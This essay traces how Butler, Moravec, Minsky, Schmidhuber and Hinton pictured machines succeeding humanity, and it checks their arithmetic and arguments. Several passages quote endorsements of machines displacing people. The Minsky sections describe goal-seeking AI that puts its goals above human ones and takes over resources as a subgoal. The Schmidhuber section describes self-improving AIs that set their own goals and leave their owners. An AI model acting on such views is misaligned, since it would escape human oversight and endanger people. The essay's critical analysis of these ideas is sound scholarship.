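# AI pioneers who cast machines as humanity's evolutionary heirs: Minsky, Schmidhuber and Hinton

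## The idea of machine descendants before 1994

Marvin Minsky, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Geoffrey Hinton helped found modern artificial intelligence, and all three have described thinking machines as the stage of evolution after humans. Succession here means that machines take over from humans as the leading form of intelligence, whether or not any humans survive.

Minsky (1994) answered the question in the title of *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*: "Yes, but they will be our children." *Scientific American*, which ran the article, said he had built the first neural network learning machine, in 1951, and co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A neural network is a system of simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that learns by adjusting the strength of its connections. In 1997, Schmidhuber and his student Sepp Hochreiter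 published Long Short-Term Memory, a network design widely used for speech and language. *Jürgen Schmidhuber* (Tian, 2024) reports that Apple's Siri and Google's translation service both adopted it. In TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, Schmidhuber says, "We are not going to stay the crown of creation." Hinton did fundamental work on back-propagation, a method for training neural networks by working backwards from their errors, and shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2018. In May 2023, as he was leaving Google, he called it conceivable that "humanity is just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence" (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*).

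None of them had the idea first. It is older than the computer.

### Butler's successors

On 13 June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species* appeared, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who kept sheep in the colony and later wrote the satirical novel *Erewhon*. In the letter, titled *Darwin among the Machines*, Butler first compared a simple lever with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day. Machinery, he wrote, seemed to have changed far faster than any animal or plant. He proposed to treat machines as a new kingdom of life with its own natural history. He wrote that some machines have useless leftover parts, as animals do, and that the small watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. In his account, usefulness to people does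 for machines what natural selection does for living things.

Butler concluded that humans are "creating our own successors". He argued that engineers were steadily giving machines the power to regulate themselves, and that this power would be to machines what intellect has been to us. He expected people to become the inferior race, as horses and dogs are to man, but to live comfortably. Machines would have good reason to be kind, since they would depend on people to build, feed and repair them. Butler saw that this comfort would last only while machines could not reproduce on their own. He pointed out that machines already helped to make machines, and that it was in people's interest to carry this further.

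He then called for a war to destroy every machine, without exception, and said that anyone who called this impossible had only shown that the servitude had begun. It is hard to judge how seriously he meant it. At least part of the letter is a joke, since he also imagines a fertile union between two steam engines and argues that meat-eating has on balance made farm animals happier. Still, his reasoning is orderly. He describes a mechanism, forecasts its outcome and judges that outcome a disaster.

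Two years later Butler argued the opposite in the same newspaper. In "Lucubratio Ebria", reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), he wrote that the earlier correspondent (himself) had been wrong to treat machines as creatures, because they are extra limbs. For Butler, a man with an umbrella, a pocket-book and spectacles has added organs to his body, and a railway train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. On this view, machines are part of a growing humanity and do not succeed it.

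### Evolution by design

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, put dates and quantities to the idea in his book *Mind Children* (Harvard University Press, 1988). John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had reviewed the manuscript for the press. In his *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), he recommended publication, though he found only some of the ideas convincing.

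Moravec described the history of life as a history of stored information. In natural selection, offspring vary by chance, and the variants that leave more descendants become more common. The process has no foresight, and what an animal learns in its lifetime does not enter its genes. Learning is faster because it does not need a new body for each experiment, but the knowledge is lost when the learner dies unless the learner can teach others. Language and writing let knowledge outlast the people who learned it. Moravec argued that culture still needs human bodies to carry it, but will stop needing them once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves. He called this a "genetic takeover".

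Machine descendants would evolve under different rules from animals. Designers can aim at a goal and load everything the last model learned into the next one. They can also make large changes. Radios went from vacuum tubes to transistors and kept the same circuit plan, whereas no animal species could switch to iron bones. Yet Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, thought Darwinian selection would remain "the final arbiter". Even a superintelligence (an AI much more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks) would foresee the future only dimly, especially when dealing with minds more complex than its own, and those that made big mistakes would perish.

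To estimate how far off such machines were, Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, started from the retina, the best understood large part of the human nervous system. About a million nerve fibres carry its output to the brain, each delivering some ten results a second, and a computer-vision program needs at least 100 instructions to produce one such result. The retina therefore does the work of

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second,

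about the speed of the fastest commercial supercomputer of the time, the Cray 2. Scaling up to the whole brain called for a multiplier. The brain has roughly 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume, and Moravec settled on 10,000 as a compromise, which makes ten trillion instructions a second.

The cost of computing had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, supercomputers would make up their factor of 10,000 in about 27 years and desk computers their factor of a million in 40, in line with what Moravec wrote. The multiplier is plainly a guess, but a tenfold error in it moves the date by less than seven years, because the cost of computing falls tenfold in that time. Moravec (1999), in *Rise of the Robots*, raised the requirement tenfold to 100 trillion instructions a second, the figure that brain volume alone would have given, and expected robots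 to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

Fast computers would be no use without programs, and Moravec proposed to develop these by retracing the evolution of animals. Computers at Carnegie Mellon could play grandmaster chess, but no robot could see and pick up the pieces as well as an average person. He reasoned that our ancestors had practised seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, but abstract thought for perhaps less than a hundred thousand. He therefore planned to build the older skills first. His 1994 text describes four generations of general-purpose robots, each lasting about a decade.

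| Years | Million instructions a second | Animal parallel | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | Moving about and handling objects |
| 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learning from success and failure |
| 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Primate | Simulating the world before acting |
| 2030–2040 | 30,000,000 | Human | Reasoning |

A reptile-class robot that gets stuck in a cramped kitchen stays stuck until somebody changes the kitchen or the software. A mammal-class robot makes false starts but usually finds a way round. A primate-class robot rehearses the job in simulation and can imitate a person it has watched. A human-class robot can take an order as general as "make a smarter robot", and from then on the machines design their own successors. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993), a longer version of the same text, gives this last class only 3 million MIPS (million instructions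 per second). This looks like a slip, because each of the other steps multiplies the power by about thirty, the rate needed for a thousandfold gain in twenty years.

Moravec himself called the parallel loose, and it is loosest at the end. He expected the conventional AI industry to perfect reasoning separately and supply it when the robots were ready, instead of reasoning growing out of the robots' animal skills. His timeline for the robots' bodies was also too short, since no mass-produced universal robot arrived between 2000 and 2010.

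### Moving a person, or making a new mind

In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec wrote of the "annoying certainty" that machines would overtake people in every area, and he wanted a way to keep up. He thought genetic engineering would not be enough, because improved humans would still be made of protein, which tolerates only a narrow range of temperature and pressure, and their neurons would still switch fewer than a thousand times a second. He proposed moving the mind out of the brain instead.

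In the version he took from *Mind Children*, the patient lies awake with the skull open and numbed. A robot surgeon lays a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the brain, scans the top few millimetres and writes a program that imitates that layer. The program receives the same inputs as the living tissue, and the surgeon adjusts it until its outputs match almost perfectly. While the patient holds down a button, electrodes replace the signals that the tissue sends to its neighbours with the program's signals. If pressing and releasing the button feel the same, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the idle cells and moves down to the next layer. Once the skull is empty, the surgeon withdraws the hand, the old body dies, and the patient wakes in a new one.

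The button tests the engineering well, but it is much weaker evidence that the original person has survived, because a program that matches the tissue's outputs will also produce the report of feeling no difference. Moravec knew this objection and answered it with his theory of pattern identity, which holds that a person is the process running in the head and body, and that whatever preserves the process preserves the person. He contrasted this with what he called the body-identity view, in which a person is a particular piece of matter and a copy is an impostor. He said that if pattern identity is right, a single instant scan would work as well as the layer-by-layer operation. The slower procedure might reassure the patient, but it would make no difference to survival.

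He also did not promise that the patient would last as a separate individual. Uploaded minds could copy themselves and trade memories, and he expected that in the long run each would remember mostly other people's experiences.

This operation is a case of gradual replacement, which exchanges a living person's body and brain for artificial parts step by step and is meant to let the person survive. A human-class robot built in a factory has a new mind that was never a living person's. Both routes can end with machine minds in charge of the world, but gradual replacement offers someone alive today survival, if pattern identity is true, while building a new mind offers them at most an heir. An author who moves from one to the other without noting this difference can make building robots sound like a way to keep living people alive.

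### Why offspring and not rivals

Moravec called future intelligent machines "mind children", seeing them as humanity's offspring. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of the 1998 sequel *Robot*, he granted that such machines could rather quickly "displace us from existence". He was less alarmed than many because he regarded them as our progeny, "ourselves in more potent form". He wrote that people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

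Whether a machine can be humanity's descendant depends on what counts as inheritance. A robot has none of our DNA, but if inheritance means knowledge, skills and values, a machine that people have built and taught may be a closer heir than a distant cousin. Moravec fully embraced the cultural view. Brad Leithauser's *New Yorker* review of *Mind Children* took its title from Moravec's remark that he had "no loyalty to DNA". In a 1995 *Wired* interview, archived by Elon University, Moravec said that robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults.

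The economist Robin Hanson later defended the phrase along the same lines. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he defined "genes" as whatever parts of us code for our own and our descendants' behaviour. He argued that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years, and that AI systems now receive many of them, from humour to law. He also argued that natural selection favours creatures that side with their descendants, even very different ones. Even if he is right about which instincts spread, it does not follow that people ought to act on them.

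Mind children also differ from human children in what they could mean for their parents. Parents die whether or not they have children, and their children are human. Mind children could displace both their human parents and the parents' other children. Leithauser (1989), in *No Loyalty to DNA*, complained that Moravec said too little about the darker moral and psychological side, and that he simply assumed the human mind to be a kind of machine. Leithauser also suspected that a deathless human might not be human at all, so that people who made themselves immortal would thereby make their species extinct.

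Moravec's plans for the middle of this century fit poorly with the idea that machines are our descendants. In the 1994 text, taxes on fully automated companies pay every human a pension, and human voters keep the machines under strict built-in laws. He saw little reason for qualms about holding even very superior minds in "disenfranchised bondage", since a designer can make a robot that enjoys the role. Anyone who wants to become a machine without limits must give up the pension, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In space, these emigrants join companies that have outlived their owners and answer to nobody. Other minds are likely to consume those who leave late and reuse their matter and useful thoughts. According to the 1998 synopsis, "tame" machines would look after the retired humans on Earth only for a while, and the future would belong to the "wild" ones.

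### Forecast, endorsement and four questions

Predicting that machines will succeed humans is different from approving of it. Butler predicted the succession and, at least on paper, declared war on it, while Moravec predicted it and approved. Hinton has told an audience that a machine takeover is his best guess and that he hopes he is wrong, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*. Calling the outcome inevitable can obscure the difference, because approval seems to have no consequences when no one can prevent the outcome. Moravec called intelligent machines a near-term inevitability, barring cataclysms, but in the same synopsis he urged people to help them along and step aside, advice that makes sense only if people could do otherwise.

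Four questions can be put to Minsky, Schmidhuber and Hinton alike:

- Will succession happen, and by what mechanism?
- Are the machines our kin in any sense that should matter to us?
- What becomes of the people who are alive when it happens?
- Would it be good, and for whom?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Someone can expect machines to replace humanity without considering them our descendants, or accept that they are our descendants and still object to what they do to us.

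## Minsky in 1994: robots as our children

Minsky borrowed the phrase "mind children" from Moravec, but he started from a different subject, ageing. *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* first discusses why people die when they do and what engineers could do about it. It turns to thinking machines only after describing how most of the body could be replaced. The text on his MIT web page is the *Scientific American* article "with some minor revisions", so its wording may differ slightly from the printed version.

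### From ageing to spare parts

Minsky argued that evolution does little to lengthen lives. Descendants multiply with each generation, so genes for breeding early spread faster than genes for living long, and natural selection barely protects adults once their young can manage alone. It may even favour parents who die and stop competing with their offspring. One kind of octopus stops eating after it spawns and starves, but removing a certain gland makes it keep eating and live twice as long. He thought humans and elephants outlive most animals because their young learn so much from the old. Human infants are so helpless that they may have needed grandparents as well as parents.

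Medicine has not raised the maximum human life span much. Minsky cited estimates by Roy Walford of the UCLA Medical School that the average life span rose from about 22 years in ancient Rome to about 50 in developed countries in 1900 and 75 in the 1990s, while the maximum stayed near 115. The figure of 115 was already slightly out of date, since Jeanne Calment of France was 119 when the article came out and lived to 122, but the maximum had still risen far less than the average.

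Minsky attributed the limit on human lifespan to wear. Every cell runs thousands of chemical processes that sometimes go wrong, and the body has no catalogue of which cells belong where, whereas a computer can restore a damaged program from a spare copy. Minsky thought the catalogue was missing because such error correction would stop mutation and leave an animal's descendants unable to adapt. This is doubtful, because a body could repair its other tissues without touching its eggs or sperm, and only mutations in those reach its descendants. His earlier point, that selection acts weakly on old adults, better explains why the catalogue is missing.

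Minsky argued that we can replace body parts we cannot repair. Hearts are pumps, muscles and bones are motors and beams, and digestive systems are chemical reactors. But anyone who exchanged their whole brain for another would lose the knowledge and processes that make up their identity. He thought replacing parts of a brain was more promising. Surgeons might graft in cultured fetal cells, which the rest of the brain could retrain, and the patient might lose little, since we probably store each piece of knowledge in several places. The next step would be to add to the brain, perhaps through millions of microscopic electrodes in the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres joining its two halves. He expected people to replace every part eventually, and wrote that in doing so "we'll be making ourselves into machines."

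This gradual replacement is the basis of Minsky's answer to whether machines will replace us. He thought it made little sense to talk of "us" and "them", because if everyone turns into a machine by stages, no separate group ever displaces people.

### Checking the sums

Minsky backed the plan with some rough calculations, and as arithmetic they hold up. (A bit is the smallest unit of information, a single yes or no.)

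| Assumption | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A person learns 2 bits a second, 12 hours a day, for 100 years | 2 × 43,200 × 36,500 | About 3.2 billion bits |
| At that rate, someone memorises Shakespeare's works (130 million bits) | 130 million ÷ 86,400 a day | About 1,500 days, or four years |
| A million builders each place 1,000 parts a second in a trillion-part machine | 1 trillion ÷ 1 billion a second | 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes |
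| An assembly machine and all its copies each make a copy every week | 30 doublings | A billion machines in 30 weeks |
| A mind runs a million times faster than ours for half a minute | 30 seconds × 1 million | 347 days |

The learning rate comes from Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research. He reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables, and later took memory tests. The participants never retained more than about two bits a second for long. At that rate, a century of learning would fit on a compact disc.

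Landauer's figure covers only what people could show that they remembered, so it does not imply that a whole person would fit on a compact disc. Minsky guessed that painting and skiing obey a similar limit, but admitted that nobody had a well-founded estimate. He proposed to copy a brain by copying the working of its parts rather than its memories. He put the number of synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells signal to each other, at around a hundred trillion, which is some 30,000 for every bit of testable memory.

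The 17-minute estimate is too low for the same reason. Minsky used a trillion-part machine as a stand-in for a brain, but a hundred trillion synapses would take those builders 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. The correction does little harm to his case, since a day is still short and another week of self-copying would double the number of builders. The real difficulties are inventing a machine that can place single atoms and copy itself, which was the aim of the field he called nanotechnology, and finding out what each synapse does.

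Minsky acknowledged that the second problem was large. Someone copying a brain would need to know how each synapse relates to the two cells it connects, and how it responds to electric fields, hormones, nutrients and other nearby chemicals. He hoped to skip most of this detail. Living systems, he argued, have evolved to be insensitive to most details of the smaller systems they depend on, so a copy needs to reproduce only the important effects that each part has on the others. This is a good reason to think a shortcut exists, but it leaves open which details a copy can omit.

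The figure for speed is the loosest. A mind a million times faster than ours would experience 114 years in an hour, close to the longest human lifespan. Minsky based the factor on the fact that events in computer chips already happened millions of times faster than events in brain cells. But brain cells all work at once, and a computer that needs many steps to imitate one step of one cell loses much of that speed advantage, so a million is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate.

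### Replaced people and new people

The article's main weakness appears in the same passage on speed, where Minsky wrote first of constructing "replacement bodies and brains" and then, two sentences later, of designing "mind-children". He moved from keeping existing people alive to making new ones without acknowledging the change, yet only replacement would give us what he promised at the start, the power to decide how long we live. Hinton has since made a similar point, that the immortality of digital minds is not available to us.

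Minsky reasoned the same way in an interview with *Discover* magazine about his later book *The Emotion Machine*. Asked how a perfect artificial brain would differ from a real one, he said, "Well, it wouldn't die," and added that "we should get rid of death." But building an artificial brain that never dies would not keep anyone else from dying.

The best reply on Minsky's behalf is that children are new persons too. They don't keep their parents alive, yet hardly anyone thinks having them is pointless. If people can care about heirs who are not themselves, perhaps they can care about heirs they built. This reply works against anyone who thinks that only personal survival could make the future worth having. It defends the article less well, because Minsky offered his readers survival first and heirs afterwards, and people who have children generally still want to prolong their own lives.

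The reply also assumes that a machine heir would be conscious. Minsky dismissed philosophers who said that machines must lack some vital ingredient. He thought every such proof assumed what it set out to prove, a "magical spark" with no detectable properties. In Horgan's profile, *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, Minsky calls consciousness a "trivial" issue and says he has solved it. Even if the philosophers' arguments were as bad as he thought, that would not show that machines are conscious. His own test in 1994 concerned what onlookers would believe. He claimed that anyone who saw a machine get stuck and try another approach, as people do, would certainly think it conscious.

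His case is stronger if gradual replacement happens before anyone builds a mind from scratch. The builders would then be machines themselves, and the new minds would join a population much like themselves, with no deep difference between "us" and "them." If the new minds come first, they will arrive among people with ordinary brains who cannot keep up, and the distinction will matter a great deal.

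The new minds have come before any copy of a human brain. As of 2026 nobody has copied even a mouse's brain, and most of the progress has been in mapping. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells and 50 million synapses. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, which holds roughly half a billion synapses. Minsky's figure for the whole human brain is 200,000 times that. A wiring map also leaves out most of what Minsky said someone would need to know about how each synapse behaves in order to copy a brain.

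Engineers build today's AI by training neural networks rather than by copying brains. They start with random weights, the adjustable numbers that hold what a network learns, and adjust them over vast amounts of text and other data until the network predicts that data well. They then train it further on particular tasks. Minsky told *Discover* that neural networks were too simple to make much progress and could not do logical reasoning. He wanted a machine that could switch between many ways of thinking, and thought five good programmers might build it in three to five years. If today's systems are our children, they came from an approach he had dismissed. They learned from what people have written, which fits the idea of cultural inheritance rather well, but no living person has become one of them.

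### Who decides, and who wants it

In a section headed "The Failures of Ethics", Minsky wrote that no popular ethical system, humanist or religious, had proved adequate for the choices already facing us, such as how many people should live on Earth and what sorts of people they should be. Artificial brains raise further questions because they need not start out as ignorant as babies. Minsky asked what these mind-children should know, how many we should make, "and who should decide their attributes?" He left these questions open, but said that traditional ethics goes wrong by treating individuals as though nothing else had value. He wanted it to also consider the sciences and cultures, which he called "super-persons". He also imagined a scheme that would review two people's minds and compile a new, merged one.

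This is another reason to welcome machine heirs, but it fits poorly with the promise of longer life. If culture and science matter most, robots could carry them on after every human had died. Minsky argued partly along these lines in *Discover*. Humans "are not the end of evolution", he said, and if the sun dies out or we destroy the planet, our culture could disappear unless we have made better physicists and engineers. In the same answer he wanted smart robots to do old people's housework and grow the vegetables, work that doesn't fit the role of an heir. A reader attracted by the promise of longer life has no obvious reason to accept the survival of culture instead.

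Minsky tried his ideas about extending life on several groups and took informal polls. At least three quarters of the audience seemed to feel that human lives were already too long. They asked whether living five hundred years would be boring, and what it would be like to outlive all one's friends. His scientist friends said they could use many centuries. Minsky did not report how many people he polled or exactly what he asked, so the polls are weak evidence of public opinion. His reaction to them shows more about his own attitude. He suspected that the majority secretly feared they did not deserve to live so long, and he wondered whether people with so little to lose might be dangerous.

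One objection Minsky took seriously was that the old must die so that the young can weed out worn-out ideas. He replied that if humans are near their intellectual limits, young humans will not reach larger ideas either. This reply is fair but incomplete, because people who never die could hold on to bad ideas, and power, for a very long time. Minsky himself was wary of cultures and sciences that "get locked into forms that resist all further growth".

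Minsky ended the article by writing that we owe our minds to the lives and deaths of all the creatures that took part in evolution, and that our job is to see that this work does not end in "meaningless waste". Here he endorsed the future he had forecast, but with little support. He had said at the start of the article that natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants. If so, the animals that lived and died were not working towards anything that we could now waste. And if we do owe them something, we could meet that duty as well by keeping humanity going as by building successors. The duty could even count against building successors, if they might destroy us.

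### The risks he described elsewhere

The article's one caution about machines getting out of control comes where Minsky imagines fields of self-powered micro-factories and advises care with "things (such as ourselves) that might be able to reproduce themselves." Minsky's (1984) *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* had gone much further ten years earlier. There he predicted that programmers would stop writing detailed instructions and instead tell intelligent programs what they wanted. He warned that the more freedom we give such programs to choose the means, the more likely we are to discover too late that they misread the goal. He also doubted that we have clear goals to give them. In his view, minds contain no pure, unmixed wishes, though people like to think that they know what they want and merely cannot express it.

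Minsky thought the "ultimate risk" was that people would build goal-seeking programs that make themselves more and more powerful. He thought people would be tempted to do this partly to avoid the effort of working out their own desires. Then "the slightest accident of careless design" would be enough for the machines to put their goals ahead of ours. Those goals might even be benevolent, as in Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*, where robots set out to protect people from themselves.

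Around 1990 Minsky had a sharper version of the argument. Muehlhauser's *Minsky on AI risk in the 80s and 90s* quotes a recollection by Eric Drexler, a nanotechnology theorist whose doctoral committee Minsky chaired. Minsky told Drexler that for an infant, learning language is a subgoal of getting a drink of water. A subgoal is an aim adopted because it helps to reach another aim. In the same way, converting the resources of the universe into computers could be a subgoal for a machine trying to play perfect chess. The machine could do this without malice, because chess has so many possible positions that more hardware would stay useful more or less indefinitely.

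Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* credits Minsky with a similar example, in which an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to the spacing of prime numbers, might take over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. The attribution is second-hand, but Drexler's memory of the chess version makes it easy to believe.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. The task evidently did not require a planet's worth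 of computers. Minsky's reasoning still holds, because it concerned a machine that is free to gather whatever helps and has no reason to stop, and perfect chess illustrates that better than a single theorem. But his remark that neural networks cannot do logical reasoning no longer holds, since Claude is a neural network.

Little of the 1984 worry reached the 1994 article, possibly because the danger hardly arises, at least at first, when a person becomes a machine gradually and keeps their own goals. The worry applies in full to a mind built from scratch, because it has whatever goals its makers managed to give it, whether or not we call it a child.

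### Weizenbaum's objection

Joseph Weizenbaum, who fled Nazi Germany for the United States in 1936, also taught at MIT and wrote ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist. Pörksen (2023), in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, published the English text of an interview that Weizenbaum gave in 1998. Pörksen asked him about a remark he attributed to Minsky, that we could be happy if the robots of the future kept us as pets. Weizenbaum declined to argue about whether such robots were possible because he considered that argument a losing game. He feared the view of human beings behind the prediction and thought that view was already doing harm.

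Weizenbaum ascribed to Minsky the statement that the brain is "merely a meat machine", and objected to both "meat" and "merely". He said that flesh is alive, but that you can do whatever you want with meat. He accepted that people process information and that science needs such comparisons, but rejected the claim that a person is nothing more than an information processor. He said such machine metaphors "destroy reverence for man, rendering his possible end seemingly bearable", and likened them to the Nazis' portrayal of Jews as vermin, which had legitimised mass murder. When Pörksen challenged the comparison, Weizenbaum said he did not mean that Moravec was a Nazi. He saw common ground in the degradation of the human and the fantasy of a perfect new man. He thought men who spoke of robots as their children did so out of "uterine envy".

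The charge of envy is a guess about motives, and the idea could be true even if the guess were right. The Nazi comparison is also hard to apply to Minsky, who wanted people to live longer and thought it more respectful to call someone a marvellous machine than to credit their virtues to a spark they had done nothing to earn. But the complaint that the idea makes humanity's end bearable does apply to the 1994 article. Minsky had already dropped the distinction between "us" and "them", though no one's brain had yet been replaced, and without that distinction the end of humanity no longer looks like a loss.

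Weizenbaum expected intelligent machines of this kind only after many more generations, which now looks much too slow, but his last argument does not depend on the date. He told Pörksen that every human being is the result of a personal history, so a machine that looked and moved exactly like a person would still not be human, because its history would be different. This argument applies to a mind that engineers train in a data centre, but not to a patient whose brain is replaced piece by piece over many years, because the patient has a single biography from birth. Minsky treated these two cases as one. Weizenbaum's test distinguishes them, and it gives no reason to deny that the patient is still human.

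## Schmidhuber: AI that spreads through the galaxy without us

Schmidhuber's forecast began with a plan he made as a boy in the 1970s to build an AI that would learn to become much smarter than he was and solve the problems he could not, so that he could retire. Schmidhuber (2024) recalled in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* that his mother called him crazy, as did his fellow students in the 1980s. In 2017 he wrote in Scientific American's *Falling Walls* that these AIs were also meant to colonise the universe, "expanding the realm of intelligence". Unlike Minsky, who hoped to turn living people into machines, Schmidhuber envisions people building the first machines and staying behind.

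The steps he predicts have hardly changed since. Machines learn to improve how they learn. They set their own goals, and they notice that nearly all matter and energy lie beyond Earth. They build factories that copy themselves, first in the asteroid belt and then around other stars. Once receivers are in place, AIs travel between them as data sent by radio.

### A machine that proves its own improvements

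His 1987 diploma thesis tackled the first step with genetic programming, which breeds computer programs by varying them and keeping the best. As Schmidhuber (2026) explains in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, he applied the method to itself, to breed better ways of breeding programs, then better ways of finding those, and so on.

The purest version came in 2003 with *Gödel Machines*. Schmidhuber named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves. A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. One works on the task, perhaps badly. The other looks for proofs about the machine itself. It starts from axioms that describe the hardware, all of the initial code (including the proof searcher) and the quantity to maximise, which is the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

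u(t) = E[ r(t+1) + r(t+2) + … + r(T) | history up to t ]

Here r is the reward at each step, T is the last step and E is the expected value. When the searcher finds a proof that a rewrite would bring more reward than keeping the old code and continuing to search, the machine makes the rewrite. Schmidhuber calls each such rewrite globally optimal, because the proof has to show that waiting for a better one would bring less reward.

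The guarantee covers only changes whose benefit follows from the axioms. Engineers can rarely prove that a change to real software will help, so they try it and look at the results. In 2006 Schmidhuber conceded that nobody had built a practical Gödel machine. He later said on the *Juergen Schmidhuber* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast that proof search adds a fixed overhead, which is negligible for enormous problems but too large for the problems people have in practice. His lab therefore also worked on neural networks, which come with no such proof.

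The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and academic partners, is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but doesn't have to prove that a change to its code will help. Instead, it edits its code and tests the new versions on programming problems. Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026) credits Schmidhuber's thesis with shaping it.

### Curiosity as a saving of bits

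The designer of a Gödel machine writes the reward into its axioms, and the machine evaluates every rewrite by that reward, so it does not choose its own goals. The second step, in which machines set their own goals, comes from a different line of Schmidhuber's work, which he calls artificial curiosity.

In the version that Schmidhuber (2008) set out in *Driven by Compression Progress*, an agent stores everything it has done and observed and keeps trying to compress this history, which means finding a shorter program that reproduces it. Anyone who knows the law of gravity can store a film of a falling apple in far fewer bits, because most of each frame follows from the frames before. The agent's curiosity reward is the number of bits it saves when its compressor improves:

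r(t+1) = C(p(t), h) − C(p(t+1), h)

Here h is the whole history so far, p(t) is the old compressor, p(t+1) is the new one, and C is the number of bits each needs to encode it. If the old compressor needs a million bits and the new one 990,000, the reward is 10,000. If the compressor then stops improving, the reward falls to zero, however short the description has become. An agent gets bored in a dark room, where it can soon predict everything, and in front of white noise, which it never learns to predict. It earns the most reward from things it cannot yet compress but can learn to.

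A curious agent chooses its own experiments, but its designer gives it the drive to compress data. Schmidhuber argued in 2024 that AIs without the freedom to choose their own experiments will never become as smart as those that have it. He may be right, but nothing in the formula implies that a curious agent would go to the asteroid belt. It might learn more from a library or a telescope than from a factory. Schmidhuber's case for expansion into space depends on a further claim that bigger AIs need more matter and energy, so gathering them becomes a subgoal of almost anything a curious machine might investigate.

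### Sunlight, asteroids and distances

On energy he is right. The share of sunlight that Earth catches is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as its orbit:

(6,371 km ÷ 149.6 million km)² ÷ 4 ≈ 0.00000000045

That is one part in 2.2 billion, which fits both the "less than a billionth" in his essay and the factor of two billion he gave Fridman.

Schmidhuber's prediction about factories is harder to meet. Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s* reports that at the WIRED2016 conference he predicted "trillions of self-replicating robot factories" in the asteroid belt in 2050. The belt has enough material to give a trillion factories more than two million tonnes each. But going from one factory to a trillion takes 40 doublings. If the first started work at the end of 2026, the number would have to double about every seven months to reach a trillion by 2050.

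No such factory exists. Schmidhuber told Tian in 2024 that even a 3D printer cannot make a complete copy of itself. It needs other machines to mine and refine the raw materials and make the parts it cannot print, and people to manage and repair everything. He expects self-copying machines to be built because a society of them would be "the ultimate form of scaling" and would make its owners very rich. But those owners will want the machines to send something back, so the profit motive doesn't explain why the machines would stop working for them and leave.

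Schmidhuber expected AI to colonise the galaxy "a few million years" after 2050, so Futurism's headline is wrong on this point. By 2017 he had shortened this to a few hundred thousand years, both in his essay and in the speech that TelecomTV reported. The far edge of the Milky Way is roughly 75,000 light years away. Reaching it in three million years requires an average speed of 2.5 percent of the speed of light, including stops to build new factories. Reaching it in 300,000 years requires 25 percent. The Voyager 1 probe, at 17 kilometres a second, would need about 1.3 billion years. Radio does not speed up the first crossing because, as Schmidhuber acknowledged, the receivers have to be delivered first. Both of his timescales are consistent with the laws of physics and short compared with the age of the galaxy, so the tenfold difference barely affects his argument.

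He overreached when he told Tian that AI would take over the entire visible universe within a few tens of billions of years. Because the expansion of space is speeding up, even a signal sent today at the speed of light could only ever reach about a twentieth of the volume we can see. In his 2017 essay, he wrote more carefully of the "reachable" universe.

If intelligence spreads this easily, it is odd that we see no sign of it elsewhere. As a boy, Schmidhuber wondered whether the vast regions between clusters of galaxies looked empty because civilisations were using up all the starlight, until he learned that gravity explains the emptiness. He then wondered the same about dark matter, but could not see why such civilisations would have left any stars shining in our galaxy. He told Fridman he now thinks it plausible that we are the first, at least within a few hundred million light years.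 If so, he warned, a nuclear war here could affect the whole universe.

### History converging on 2040

Schmidhuber also has an argument that the great change must come soon. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, written in 2006, Schmidhuber listed the turning points of human history and found each one half as far from the year 2040 as the one before. He counted in lifetimes of 80 years, which gives these dates:

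| Lifetimes before 2040 | Date | Turning point |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 38,900 BC | Modern humans spread from Africa |
| 256 | 18,400 BC | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | 8200 BC | Agriculture |
| 64 | 3100 BC | Writing and the first high civilisations |
| 32 | 520 BC | Greek science and democracy; major Asian religions |
| 16 | AD 760 | Printing in China; Islamic science |
| 8 | 1400 | The largest empire ever; guns; the Renaissance |
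| 4 | 1720 | The Enlightenment; steam engines |
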